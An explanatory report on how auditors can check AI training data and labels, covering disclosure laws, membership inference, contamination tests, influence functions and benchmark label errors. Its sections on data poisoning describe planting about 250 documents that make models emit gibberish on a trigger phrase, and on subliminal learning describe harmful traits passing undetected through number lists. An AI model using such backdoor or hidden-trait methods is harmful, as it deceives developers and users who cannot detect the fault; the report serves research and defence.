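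Governments have started to require summaries of training data. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to provide a "high-level summary" covering twelve categories, including data sources, personal information, copyrighted material and synthetic data. The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" from developers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's 2025 template, developers give the size of the data in broad bands and name large public datasets. For scraped web pages, they must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, with a lighter rule for small companies. A copyright holder can check that list for a large website, but an auditor can't use it to find out whether 250 particular documents were in the training data.

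*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes early compliance with these laws as vague. In its California disclosure, OpenAI lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, categories that would fit almost any large language model. Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to disclose little. xAI has challenged the California law, arguing that it forces companies to disclose trade secrets. It lost in federal court in March 2026 and is appealing.

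Orr doubts that more detail of the same kind would help much. A list of contents does not explain why a developer included some things and dropped others, or how its web crawler selected pages. C4's word filter supports this argument. An accurate summary of the finished corpus would have described it as filtered English web text, which would have given readers no hint of what English text the filter had removed.

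### What Article 10 will demand

For some systems, European law goes beyond disclosure and sets a standard for the data. Article 10 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. These requirements are judged against the system's intended purpose. The official summary above the text omits "to the best extent possible" and gives the standard as "free of errors", which probably no large dataset could meet.

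The article also requires developers to manage things that an inspection of the finished data would miss: where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, what they assumed it measures, and what gaps it has. They must also look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination. The law sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", so an auditor will need technical standards to apply the term.

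Those standards are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives this as one reason for postponing the rules. The other is that national authorities were slow to set up their systems for assessing compliance. The requirements had been due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to a summary by the law firm VdA. As of December 2026, auditors cannot yet hold developers to what Article 10 will require them to show.

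### Testing for membership from outside

An auditor who has a model but not its training data can try membership inference, which tests whether a given document was in that data. Documents in the training data are called members. Models tend to predict text they were trained on slightly better than other text, and the method relies on this difference.

A good prediction alone proves little, because some text is easy for any model to predict. The auditor therefore needs a comparison group of documents that are known not to be members. They start from the assumption that the document in question is not a member either, and calculate how surprising its score would be in that case:

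p = (1 + number of known non-members that score at least as high) / (1 + number of known non-members)

If one of 99 known non-members scores at least as high as the document, p is 2/100, or 0.02. An auditor who accuses the developer whenever p is 0.02 or less will wrongly accuse in at most 2% of the cases where the document was not used. This share is the false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of real members that the test detects. Both rates are needed to judge a test, since one that flags every document will detect every member.

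Researchers often also report a single figure, the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 50%. A test with a respectable AUC can still be useless for making accusations, because they need a very low false positive rate.

### When the test detects the date

To check whether such a test works, researchers need documents that they know were or were not in the training data. For large language models, they often took members from sources probably in the training data and non-members from text published after training ended. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight such collections. They built "blind" tests, which look only at the documents and never use the model, so they cannot detect anything about its training. On all eight collections,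 the blind tests beat the best published results from methods that used the model.

| Collection | False positive rate | Members caught by the best published method | Members caught without using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg (books) | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Scientific papers, earlier months against March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
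| Scientific papers, February against March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The members in WikiMIA are pages about events before 2017, and the non-members are pages about events from 2023 on. Checking whether a page mentions a date in 2023 or later identified 52.3% of members, and a classifier that counted words did much better. For the scientific papers, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if all its citations were from before 2022.

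Attempts to match the two groups more closely did not fully solve the problem. For LAION-MI, researchers translated foreign-language captions into English to serve as non-members, then selected those that were hard to tell from members on average, but unusual captions could still be used to tell the two groups apart. Even groups of papers written one month apart could be distinguished, because papers from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely to mention it as papers from February.

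The published methods may have detected more than dates and style, but those alone could have produced their scores, so the scores were not evidence that the methods detect training. The cleanest remedy is to test the methods on a model whose developers split one collection at random and trained on only part of it. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes another control for cases where no such split exists, in which the auditor repeats the whole test on a second model trained on different data. If the test appears to find members there too, it is responding to differences between the documents, and only the extra accuracy on the first model counts as evidence.

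### Proof about a collection, doubt about each document

A publisher may want to know whether a developer trained on its whole archive, as it suspects, and which articles were used. Niu, Ge and Huang treat these as separate questions in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (November 2026) and set an error limit for each.

They split each document into passages and calculate a p-value for each. A model may have memorised only one passage of a long paper, and ordinary averaging would hide this. They therefore convert each p-value to cot(πp) before averaging, which gives very small p-values much more weight. Suppose one of eight passages has a p-value of 0.001 and the other seven have 0.5, which is no evidence either way. The first becomes 318 and the others become 0, so the average is about 40. If all eight were 0.5, the average would be 0. They then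 compare the document's score with those of known non-members, using the formula for p above.

They tested this on scientific papers and Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers had held back some papers from training. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method caught 15.6% of the papers used in training, compared with 4.2% for a simple measure of how well the model predicts the text. This is an improvement, but it would not support many individual accusations. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 papers, 100 of which were used in training. The test would flag about 16 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900, so more than a third of the accusations would be false.

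Niu and colleagues reduce false accusations with a standard correction that makes the required p-value depend on the length of the list. If an auditor examines 100 documents and accepts that 10% of those listed may be wrong on average, they can list ten documents only if the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.01 or less. The resulting lists were reliable but short, naming fewer than 10% of the members when half the papers in a collection were members. Testing the collection as a whole was far more successful. With the same half-and-half mixture, it detected a difference from known non-members in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and in all collections of 100.

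Data from later training is easier to detect. After the researchers gave a Llama model two rounds of further training on medical questions and answers, the method caught 53% of the members at a 1% false positive rate. When half the records in a collection were members, it could identify about three-quarters of them. This is probably because the model saw these records repeatedly and recently, while a document in the original training data may have appeared only once among billions of others.

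The error limits hold only if the known non-members are "exchangeable" with the non-members under investigation, meaning that the two groups cannot be told apart by their scores. If the probability of any event differs between the groups by at most δ, the error limits can rise by up to δ. When the researchers filled the comparison group with unusually long medical answers, more than 10% of the listed records were wrongly listed in collections with few members. An auditor of a commercial model cannot measure δ directly, because that would require knowing which documents were members.

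One of the four case studies also has the problem that Das and colleagues described. It treats books published up to 2021 as members and books from 2023 as non-members, so success there could partly reflect publication dates. The other three use documents held back from the same source as non-members.

The method also needs more access than most auditors have. It uses the probability the model assigns to each token, which many commercial services no longer reveal. It requires a few documents already known to be in or out of the training data, which perhaps only the developer can supply.

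### Did the model see the exam?

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. It matters to any auditor who relies on test scores, because a model can score well by remembering. *Uncovering the Tells*, also from November 2026, offers a way to look for it without token probabilities. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, compare what a model does with and without help:

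1. They give the model the start of a document from the dataset and ask for the next token.
2. They ask again, this time with three similar documents from the same dataset placed in front.
3. They repeat this at up to 16 places in the document, chosen where its wording overlaps with the added documents.
4. They count how often the added documents turn a wrong answer into a right one, and how often they do the opposite.

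Added documents should help the model predict unfamiliar text, because they show it what such text looks like. With memorised text, the model often already predicts the next token correctly, and the added documents can make its predictions worse. The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that got worse. In one example from the model's training data, the added documents improved the prediction at 2 places and worsened it at 11, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a patent from 2025, they improved it at 10 places and worsened it at 1, for a score of 0.09.

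The researchers tried this on 11 open models with known training data. They set the threshold for each model using the other models. They correctly flagged 116 of 129 datasets that the models had been trained on and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 that they had not. Six of the nine errors involved the same collection of 2025 patents.

Lau and colleagues' unseen datasets were mostly newer than the seen ones, so they also ran a blind test with a classifier that used only the text. It could partly separate the two groups, with an AUC of 0.72, against 0.95 for their method. To remove the effect of dates, they trained models further on randomly chosen datasets, and their method's AUC fell to 0.86. They also took two datasets that a text classifier can tell apart perfectly and trained a model on both, on neither, or on just one. The two datasets' scores differed clearly only when the model had been trained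 on just one, and that one scored higher. This is good evidence that the method responds to training, but it is less clear how well it works on ordinary training data when there are no differences in date or style.

The method failed on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 answered as assistants about 93% of the time instead of continuing the document, so their scores mostly measured when they stopped answering that way. For two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.6, datasets that were very likely in the training data scored about the same as material from 2026. The method depends on added text changing the model's predictions, either by correcting mistakes or by disrupting correct ones, and a very capable model may show few such changes on familiar text. It also requires the auditor to write the beginning of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow. Money was not the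 obstacle, since the whole commercial experiment cost at most $133.

The researchers accept that black-box evidence cannot prove that a developer trained on particular data. A developer could check by searching its own corpus for the test questions, but none of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and test questions.

### Tracing a fault to its source

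An auditor with both the data and the model might want to know which training examples caused a particular answer. The direct method is to remove an example, train the model again and see what changes. For a large model, even one repetition could cost millions of dollars. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

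change in output if example z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples. ∇L(z) lists how steeply the error on example z rises with each parameter, and ∇f does the same for the output of interest. H, the Hessian, is a table of how each parameter's slope changes when any other parameter changes.

Suppose a model has one parameter, which it uses to summarise the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and its error is half the squared distance from each number, averaged. Training sets the parameter to the mean, 5. For the example 9, the slope of the error is then 5 − 9 = −4, and both H and ∇f are 1. The formula predicts that removing the 9 changes the result by −4/3, to 3.67, but retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3. The formula is approximate even for a model this simple, though it gets more accurate when each example is a smaller part of the data.

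The formula is hard to compute because its terms are so large. The gradient ∇L(z) has as many entries as the model has parameters, and the auditor needs one gradient for every training example that might be responsible. Calculating them all takes about as much work as going through the training data once more. The matrix H has as many entries as the square of the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, H would have 10¹⁸ entries and take up about four million terabytes, and the formula requires inverting it.

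Researchers therefore use approximations. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They approximated H separately for each layer and used methods that need less computation to choose which training passages to examine. The most influential passages often shared words with the answer in small models, but were more often about related ideas in larger ones. This helps researchers understand how models generalise, but an auditor looking for the cause of one fault needs to know that the top-ranked passage actually caused it.

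One reason to doubt this is that the formula assumes training has settled at a minimum, where no small change to the parameters would reduce the error. Large networks usually stop before that, and they have many possible end points. The order of the data affects which one they reach. Suppose a one-parameter model starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example. If it sees 2 and then 4, it goes to 1 and then 2.5. If it sees 4 and then 2, it goes to 2 and stays there. The same examples therefore have different effects depending on their order. The random starting values, which depend on a number called the seed, also influence the end point and the effects of the examples.

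An example's effect can easily be smaller than this random variation. Suppose that removing one document changes the probability of a certain answer by 0.1 percentage points, while changing the seed typically changes it by 2 points. To measure the document's effect to within about half its size, an auditor would need to train the model roughly 3,200 times with the document and 3,200 times without it. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution in Deep Learning* (2023), Elisa Nguyen and colleagues found that the effect of single examples in small networks was often too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. They recommended estimating such effects only for answers that certain examples influence consistently.

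A fault is easier to trace when many similar training examples caused it. This was probably true of the Russian answers. Anthropic's researchers needed only a good guess and a search to trace them, and didn't have to calculate the influence of every document.

### Few bad documents are enough

Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) tested whether rare content in training data can change a model's behaviour. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, is a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and poisoned the training data, which means adding documents to change what a model does. The added documents trained the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

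About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. If this pattern continues, random sampling will get worse at finding poisoned documents as corpora grow, because the same number of them will make up a smaller share of the text.

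The researchers don't know whether the pattern holds for much larger models or for behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish, such as writing insecure code. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. A filter that removes nonsense might catch these documents, but poison that looks like ordinary text would be harder to filter out. The model would behave normally until the phrase appeared, so ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal the fault.

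### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A person who read one of the 250 documents in the poisoning experiment could at least see that something was wrong with it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues describe data with no visible sign of a problem. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that broke the required format or contained anything but numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

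The same thing happened with harmful traits. A model that the researchers had trained to behave badly passed on some of that behavior through lists of numbers, even after they removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Neither human readers nor automated classifiers could reliably find the trait in the data.

The cause seems to be the models' shared starting parameters rather than any hidden message. When two models start from the same parameters, training one to imitate the other's outputs pulls its parameters towards the other's, whatever the outputs are about. Cloud and colleagues proved this for a single small training step. This mechanism also explains the main limit they found, which is that the effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different starting models.

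Later work suggests that the effect is also fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced much of it to a small number of tokens where models with different traits would have produced different output. Rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by paraphrasing generated data or generating it with a different model.

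An auditor who has only the lists of numbers cannot tell whether the developer took either precaution. They would need to know which model wrote the data, what that model had been trained or told to do, and whether it shared a starting point with the model under audit. Developers now use large amounts of text written by other models, so these questions come up often. California's law requires developers to say whether they used synthetic data, but a "yes" does not identify the model that wrote it.

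## How would anyone know that the labels are correct?

An auditor can show that a label is wrong only by comparing it with a better one. The better label has to come from a person or a model, and both make mistakes. The auditor could check the second set of labels against a third, but the third could also contain mistakes. Eventually people stop checking and treat the latest labels as correct.

The share of labels found to be wrong in ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers, depends on how far the checking goes. Its validation set, which serves as a public test set, has 50,000 photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000 classes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) confirmed 2,916 wrong labels, or about 6%. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel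 and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the same photographs and put the share at about 12%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) calculates a share of 15.7% from an earlier relabelling, called ReaL. The two relabellings agree for only 86% of the images on whether the original label was right.

### Relabelling ImageNet

ImageNet's creators collected photographs by searching for each class name, then asked online workers to check whether the name fit each photograph. The label often reflects the search query rather than the most prominent object. To create ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague trained seven annotators to look for objects from all 1,000 classes and draw a box around each one.

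The annotators found that 33.3% of the photographs show objects from several classes, so the original label may be right but is not the only right answer. Another 3.8% show nothing from any of the classes and so have no correct label. These make up about a third of the 12% that are wrongly labelled. Some errors were obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but others took research. The annotators reclassified a "Saharan horned viper" as a sidewinder, a nearly identical species, after a reverse image search traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

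The team had planned to write the guidelines first, using published analyses of ImageNet's faults, and then apply them. This failed because many questions, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face, came up only when someone looked at a particular picture. The team added tags for toys and drawings and for reflections. It had also asked annotators to label every visible object, but those who zoomed in kept finding things a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from context. The labels then depended on how hard each annotator had looked, so the team limited the task to objects that people notice at once.

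Some class names and definitions also didn't fit their pictures. The class "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. Another class is defined as the spike of a grain plant, but most of its pictures show corn. The team preferred to rewrite such definitions rather than discard the pictures. This was reasonable, but nobody can count the errors until the definitions are settled, because a picture that is mislabeled under the old definition may be correctly labeled under the new one.

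The new labels have faults too. All the annotators were European, none was a wildlife expert, and the model suggestions they saw may have influenced them. A second round of checking was still under way when the paper came out. An earlier study of 625 of the classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), had annotators reconsider images where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels. The annotators didn't know which answer came from the model, and in about half of these cases they adopted its answer or added it to their own.

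### What the new labels did to model scores

Volkov and colleagues rescored several models on the 48,114 images that contain at least one of the classes. The table shows two general-purpose models that accept both text and images and two classifiers trained on ImageNet's own training labels.

| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels | Accuracy on single-class images with a wrong original label |
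|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (general-purpose) | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL (general-purpose) | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNetV2 (trained on ImageNet) | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet) | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |

Part of the improvement comes from more generous scoring, since any of an image's valid classes now counts as correct. But that doesn't explain the last column, where each image has one class and the general-purpose models do better. A likely reason is that EVA-02 learned from labels with the same kinds of error as the original test labels, so it often gave wrong answers that were scored as correct. Its lead over GPT-5.4, which the original labels had exaggerated, fell from 19 points to 14.

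### Hard tests collect wrong labels

When models score close to 100% on a test, researchers often build a harder one by keeping only the examples that models get wrong. But a model is also marked wrong when its answer is right and the label is wrong. Guo measured how often this happens by running such filters on ImageNet's validation set and comparing the images they kept with ReImageNet.

All 66 classifiers in one group got the same 1,892 images wrong, or 3.8% of the set. Of those with a definite new label, 61% had a wrong original label. The share for the whole set was 11.1%, slightly below 12% partly because Guo left out images whose annotators were unsure. The two shares are related by

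θ = πc / f

Suppose π is the share of labels that are wrong before filtering, θ is the share that are wrong after filtering, and f is the share of all images that pass the filter. The share of mislabelled images that pass is then c = θf/π = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 = 0.21, or about a fifth.

By the same figures, out of 10,000 images, 1,110 are mislabelled and 8,890 are not. The filter keeps 380, of which 232 are mislabelled and 148 are not. It keeps 21% of the mislabelled images but only 1.7% of the others. Many of those 148 correctly labelled images show several objects. Only 11% of the images it keeps show one correctly labelled object that no model recognises, which is what the filter is meant to find.

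Stricter filters leave a larger share of wrong labels, which rises by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of remaining images halves. Guo fitted a curve to this pattern and used it to predict the results of published filters applied to the ImageNet images. The curve predicted 41.5% wrong labels for the filter behind the ImageNet-D benchmark, and the measured share was 41.4%. It predicted 46% for the strictest filter on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs, but the actual share was 67%.

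ImageNet-A is the main exception. Its filter lets the model choose among only 200 classes. With fewer options, the model picks the given label more often, whether or not that label is right, so fewer images survive the filter, but those that do are no more likely to be mislabelled. The curve predicted 60.4% wrong labels for this filter, and Guo measured 24.1%. People then selected clear pictures of single objects. One annotator, who did not see any model's answers, checked 200 images from the published benchmark and judged 10% of the labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. The annotator could not decide on 60 of the images, so the true share could be quite different.

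Wrong labels don't necessarily change which model scores highest. In ImageNet-Hard, another filtered benchmark, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among their accepted answers. When Guo accepted only the classes that ReImageNet found in each picture, the best model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. Adding the new classes to the old labels instead raised the best score by 8 points, but this also gives credit for wrong answers.

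### Finding suspect labels with a classifier

A filter that keeps what models get wrong is, in effect, a detector of label errors whose output people have mistaken for a hard test. Researchers also build detectors on purpose, so that people need to recheck only a small part of a dataset. A widely used method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out as follows:

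1. Divide the data into parts. Train a classifier on all but one part, have it give a probability for every class on the part left out, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each class, average the probability that the classifier gives to that class over the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. If an example's probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold, count it as a likely error. If several classes qualify, take the most probable.
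4. Use the counts to estimate how often people label one class as another, and send the most suspicious examples to human reviewers.

Suppose an image is labelled "fox", but the classifier assigns it a probability of 0.15 for fox and 0.85 for dog. If the threshold for dog is 0.8, the method flags the image as a probable dog. If the classifier is unusually confident about dogs, the threshold might be 0.9, and the method would not flag the image. The thresholds stop the method from flagging too many examples merely because the classifier is overconfident about one class.

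The method assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class. People may confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs, but every picture of a leopard must be equally likely to get the wrong label. In real collections, blurred or unusual pictures are probably mislabelled more often. The proofs also require the correct label to be the most common one for each class. If most pictures of a species carry the wrong name, the classifier learns that name.

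Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used this method in their 2021 study of ten widely used test sets. Five online workers reviewed each flagged example selected for checking, and it counted as an error if fewer than three of them supported the original label. On average, 51% of the examples they reviewed were errors, but only 15 out of 100 were for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The researchers estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels across the test sets were wrong. This is a minimum because nobody checked the examples that the method did not flag, which is one reason their figure for ImageNet is half that of Volkov and colleagues.

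### Combining several annotators

When several people label the same examples, a majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a better method in 1979. It starts from the majority answers and uses them to estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the probable true answers, giving reliable annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

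Suppose one doctor, who is right 95% of the time, calls a lesion malignant, while two others, who are each right 60% of the time, call it benign. If both diagnoses were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of malignant are

(0.95 / 0.05) ÷ (0.60 / 0.40)² = 19 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 8.4

The probability that the lesion is malignant is therefore about 89%, even though the vote was two to one against.

This calculation assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. If the two less reliable doctors learned the same wrong rule at the same hospital, the calculation still counts their matching labels as two independent pieces of evidence. If most annotators share a misconception, the method treats it as the truth and rates the one expert who disagrees as unreliable. Adding more annotators who share the misconception doesn't help. Volkov and colleagues cite a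 study of bird photographs in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten labels from online workers.

### Using the pattern of models' answers

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, compares how people of different ability answer each question. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied it to 114 models and about 21,000 test questions. They modelled the probability that a model's answer matches the official answer as

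P = c + (d − c) × σ(a × (ability − b))

The function σ rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. The question's difficulty is b, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Very weak models match the official answer with probability c, and very strong ones with probability d. For a good question, d should be close to 1. If the official answer is wrong, stronger models will match it less often. Land and Bikel therefore fit each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flag the questions where 0 gives the better fit.

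Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong official answers, according to a reference that GPT-5.4 produced by combining the judgements of several strong models. The figure therefore partly measures whether models agree with each other. Simply counting how many of the ten best models rejected the official answer did nearly as well, at 91.5%. Both methods assume that the strongest models are right when they agree, so if those models share a mistake, either method will flag a correct label.

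Some of the errors had spread from one benchmark to another because developers copied old questions into new tests without rechecking the answers. Wrong labels can also help expose contamination. One highly ranked model, trained to grade other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the labels flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen those labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks.

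### How well do model judges find wrong labels?

An auditor can also show a model the question and its label and ask whether the label is right. Guo tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, flagging a label only if both models classified it as wrong. Precision is the share of flagged labels that were wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong labels that were flagged.

| Images | Labels really wrong | Precision | Recall |
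|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, random sample | 11% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet, images kept by failure filters | 50% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-Hard, images taken from ImageNet | 32% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | not reported | 0.07 |

The reference labels come from ReImageNet, except for ImageNet-A, where they come from the single annotator. On the random sample, Guo scored ReaL, another human relabelling, against ReImageNet in the same way. Its precision was 0.36 and its recall 0.56, so the label errors flagged by the judges matched ReImageNet more often than those flagged by ReaL did.

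An auditor who knows the judges' precision and recall can correct for their mistakes. In the random sample, the judges called 7.5% of labels wrong. Multiplying that by their precision (0.68) and dividing by their recall (0.47) gives 10.9%, close to the true 11%. However, precision and recall were measured on images with trusted labels and may differ on other images. For ImageNet-A, a correction using error rates from ImageNet images gave an estimate of 0–3% wrong labels, whereas the annotator found 10%.

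A model can also have high precision but low recall. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports 98% precision for a model that looked for faulty items among 100 school mathematics questions, but precision doesn't measure how many faults the model missed. Judges can also overwhelm reviewers with complaints. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models each raised between 43 and 114 findings about 50 biology tasks. Experts had revised 17 of those tasks.

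Having models repair the faults is even riskier. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rewrote flawed questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. An automatic checker found new flaws in 56–68% of the rewritten questions.

### Error rates in language tests

MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, has been a standard test of language models for years. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) checked some of the questions by hand, against their original sources where possible, and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic language models, quotes this figure.

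The Jais developers also audited 15 sets of Arabic test questions. They collected every question that at least one strong model had got wrong, then had three other models review each one, and removed it only if all three found a serious fault. This removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% of a cultural knowledge test to 18.2% of a medical one. For about half of the removed questions, at least two of the three reviewing models identified a wrong official answer as the fault. One question, translated from English, asked how many letters a child writes when copying out the alphabet several times. The official answer was 130, which is right for five copies of the 26-letter English alphabet, but the Arabic alphabet has 28 letters, so it should have been 140.

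This procedure can't find a wrong official answer that all the strong models gave. It also tends to raise scores, because it removes only questions that some strong model got wrong. The largest Jais model's score on the medical test rose by almost 14 points, and part of that rise could have come from removing sound questions.

The share of flagged items that turn out to be wrong varies as well. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026) describes a test on Islamic scholarship for which experts reviewed 462 flagged questions and corrected 112, about a quarter. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which a model chooses the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. An earlier team had already corrected this test. Eight versions of GPT-5.5 answered its 4,917 questions, and three professional lexicographers reviewed the 363 questions on which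 at least six versions rejected the official answer. The lexicographers changed 211 answers and removed 56 questions. These numbers don't give an error rate for the whole test, because the lexicographers didn't review the other 4,554 questions.

### When corrections change the ranking

Philippov and colleagues then took each system's existing answers and scored them against the original labels, the earlier corrections and their own. SANDWiCH and ConSeC are older, specialised systems.

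| System | Original labels | First correction | Second correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |

SANDWiCH scored higher than the three large language models on the original labels, but it is about ten points behind them on the latest ones. The order of the three also changed, but the final differences between them are too small to be meaningful. GPT-5.5 gained the most from the second correction, at 3.8 points, and the correction may have favoured it because it guided the process. However, Claude Fable 5, which came out after GPT-5.5 had picked the questions, gained 3.3 points.

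Whether a correction changes a ranking depends on how far apart the models are and how differently they behave on the mislabelled items. Suppose model A is right on 90% of correctly labelled items and model B on 89%. On mislabelled items, A gives the wrong answer that the label expects half the time and the true answer 20% of the time. B gives the expected wrong answer 30% of the time and the true answer 40% of the time. A is ahead on the original labels, however many are wrong. After correction, its lead is

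0.01 × (1 − π) − 0.20 × π

where π is again the share of wrong labels. This becomes negative once π exceeds 4.8%. Below that, correcting the labels changes both scores but not the order. If the two models had behaved alike on mislabelled items, A would have stayed ahead at any error rate.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found that correcting ImageNet's labels did not change the ranking of its classifiers. But on the mislabelled images alone, larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often and gave the true answer less often than smaller ones. If the test had contained 6% more mislabelled images, the small network ResNet-18 would have scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

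### Why systematic errors are worse than random ones

Suppose a lender's clerks mistakenly swap "repaid" and "defaulted" in a random 10% of records. Customers who nearly always repay will still mostly have the label "repaid", so a network with enough data can learn the right pattern if it doesn't memorise the mistakes. If the test records contain the same kind of mistakes, even a perfect network will score only about 90%, and the low score gives the auditor a reason to check the labels.

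Now suppose the clerks make no random mistakes but record every loan to a self-employed customer as a default. A network that refuses every self-employed applicant can then score 100% on the test, because the test records contain the same error as the training records. Labels taken from harsh loan officers' past decisions cause the same problem.

Most detection methods rely on disagreement between labels and predictions, between annotators, or between strong and weak models. Random errors cause such disagreement, but a systematic error may not if the annotators and the models have all learned it. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller report that the errors people confirmed in the ten test sets they studied were mainly systematic. To look for such errors, an auditor needs someone who does not depend on the same sources to check a random sample of items, including ones that no method flagged. If this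 person finds 30 errors in 500 items, the dataset's error rate is probably between 4% and 8%, assuming that the checker is right.

Experts may still disagree with each other. On the 363 difficult word-sense questions, agreement among the three lexicographers was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of these questions may have no single right answer, which would be a problem with the task rather than the labels.

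### Errors in training labels

Labels in training data are harder to check than those in a test set, partly because there are many more of them. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, over 25 times as many as its validation set. Volkov and colleagues make no claims about the training labels. Nobody has checked whether the text that supplies a language model's next-token labels is true, and outsiders rarely see the grades used in later training.

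A network's predictions are also a poor check on the labels it was trained on, because training pushes the predictions to match those labels. Confident learning gets around this by training the classifier several times, each time leaving out part of the data. This is practical for an image classifier but far too expensive for the largest language models. A wrong label in a test set shows up when a good model's prediction differs from it, but the same error in training data may show up only later, as odd behaviour. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the right answers to some mathematics problems but then gave wrong ones, which it had perhaps memorised.

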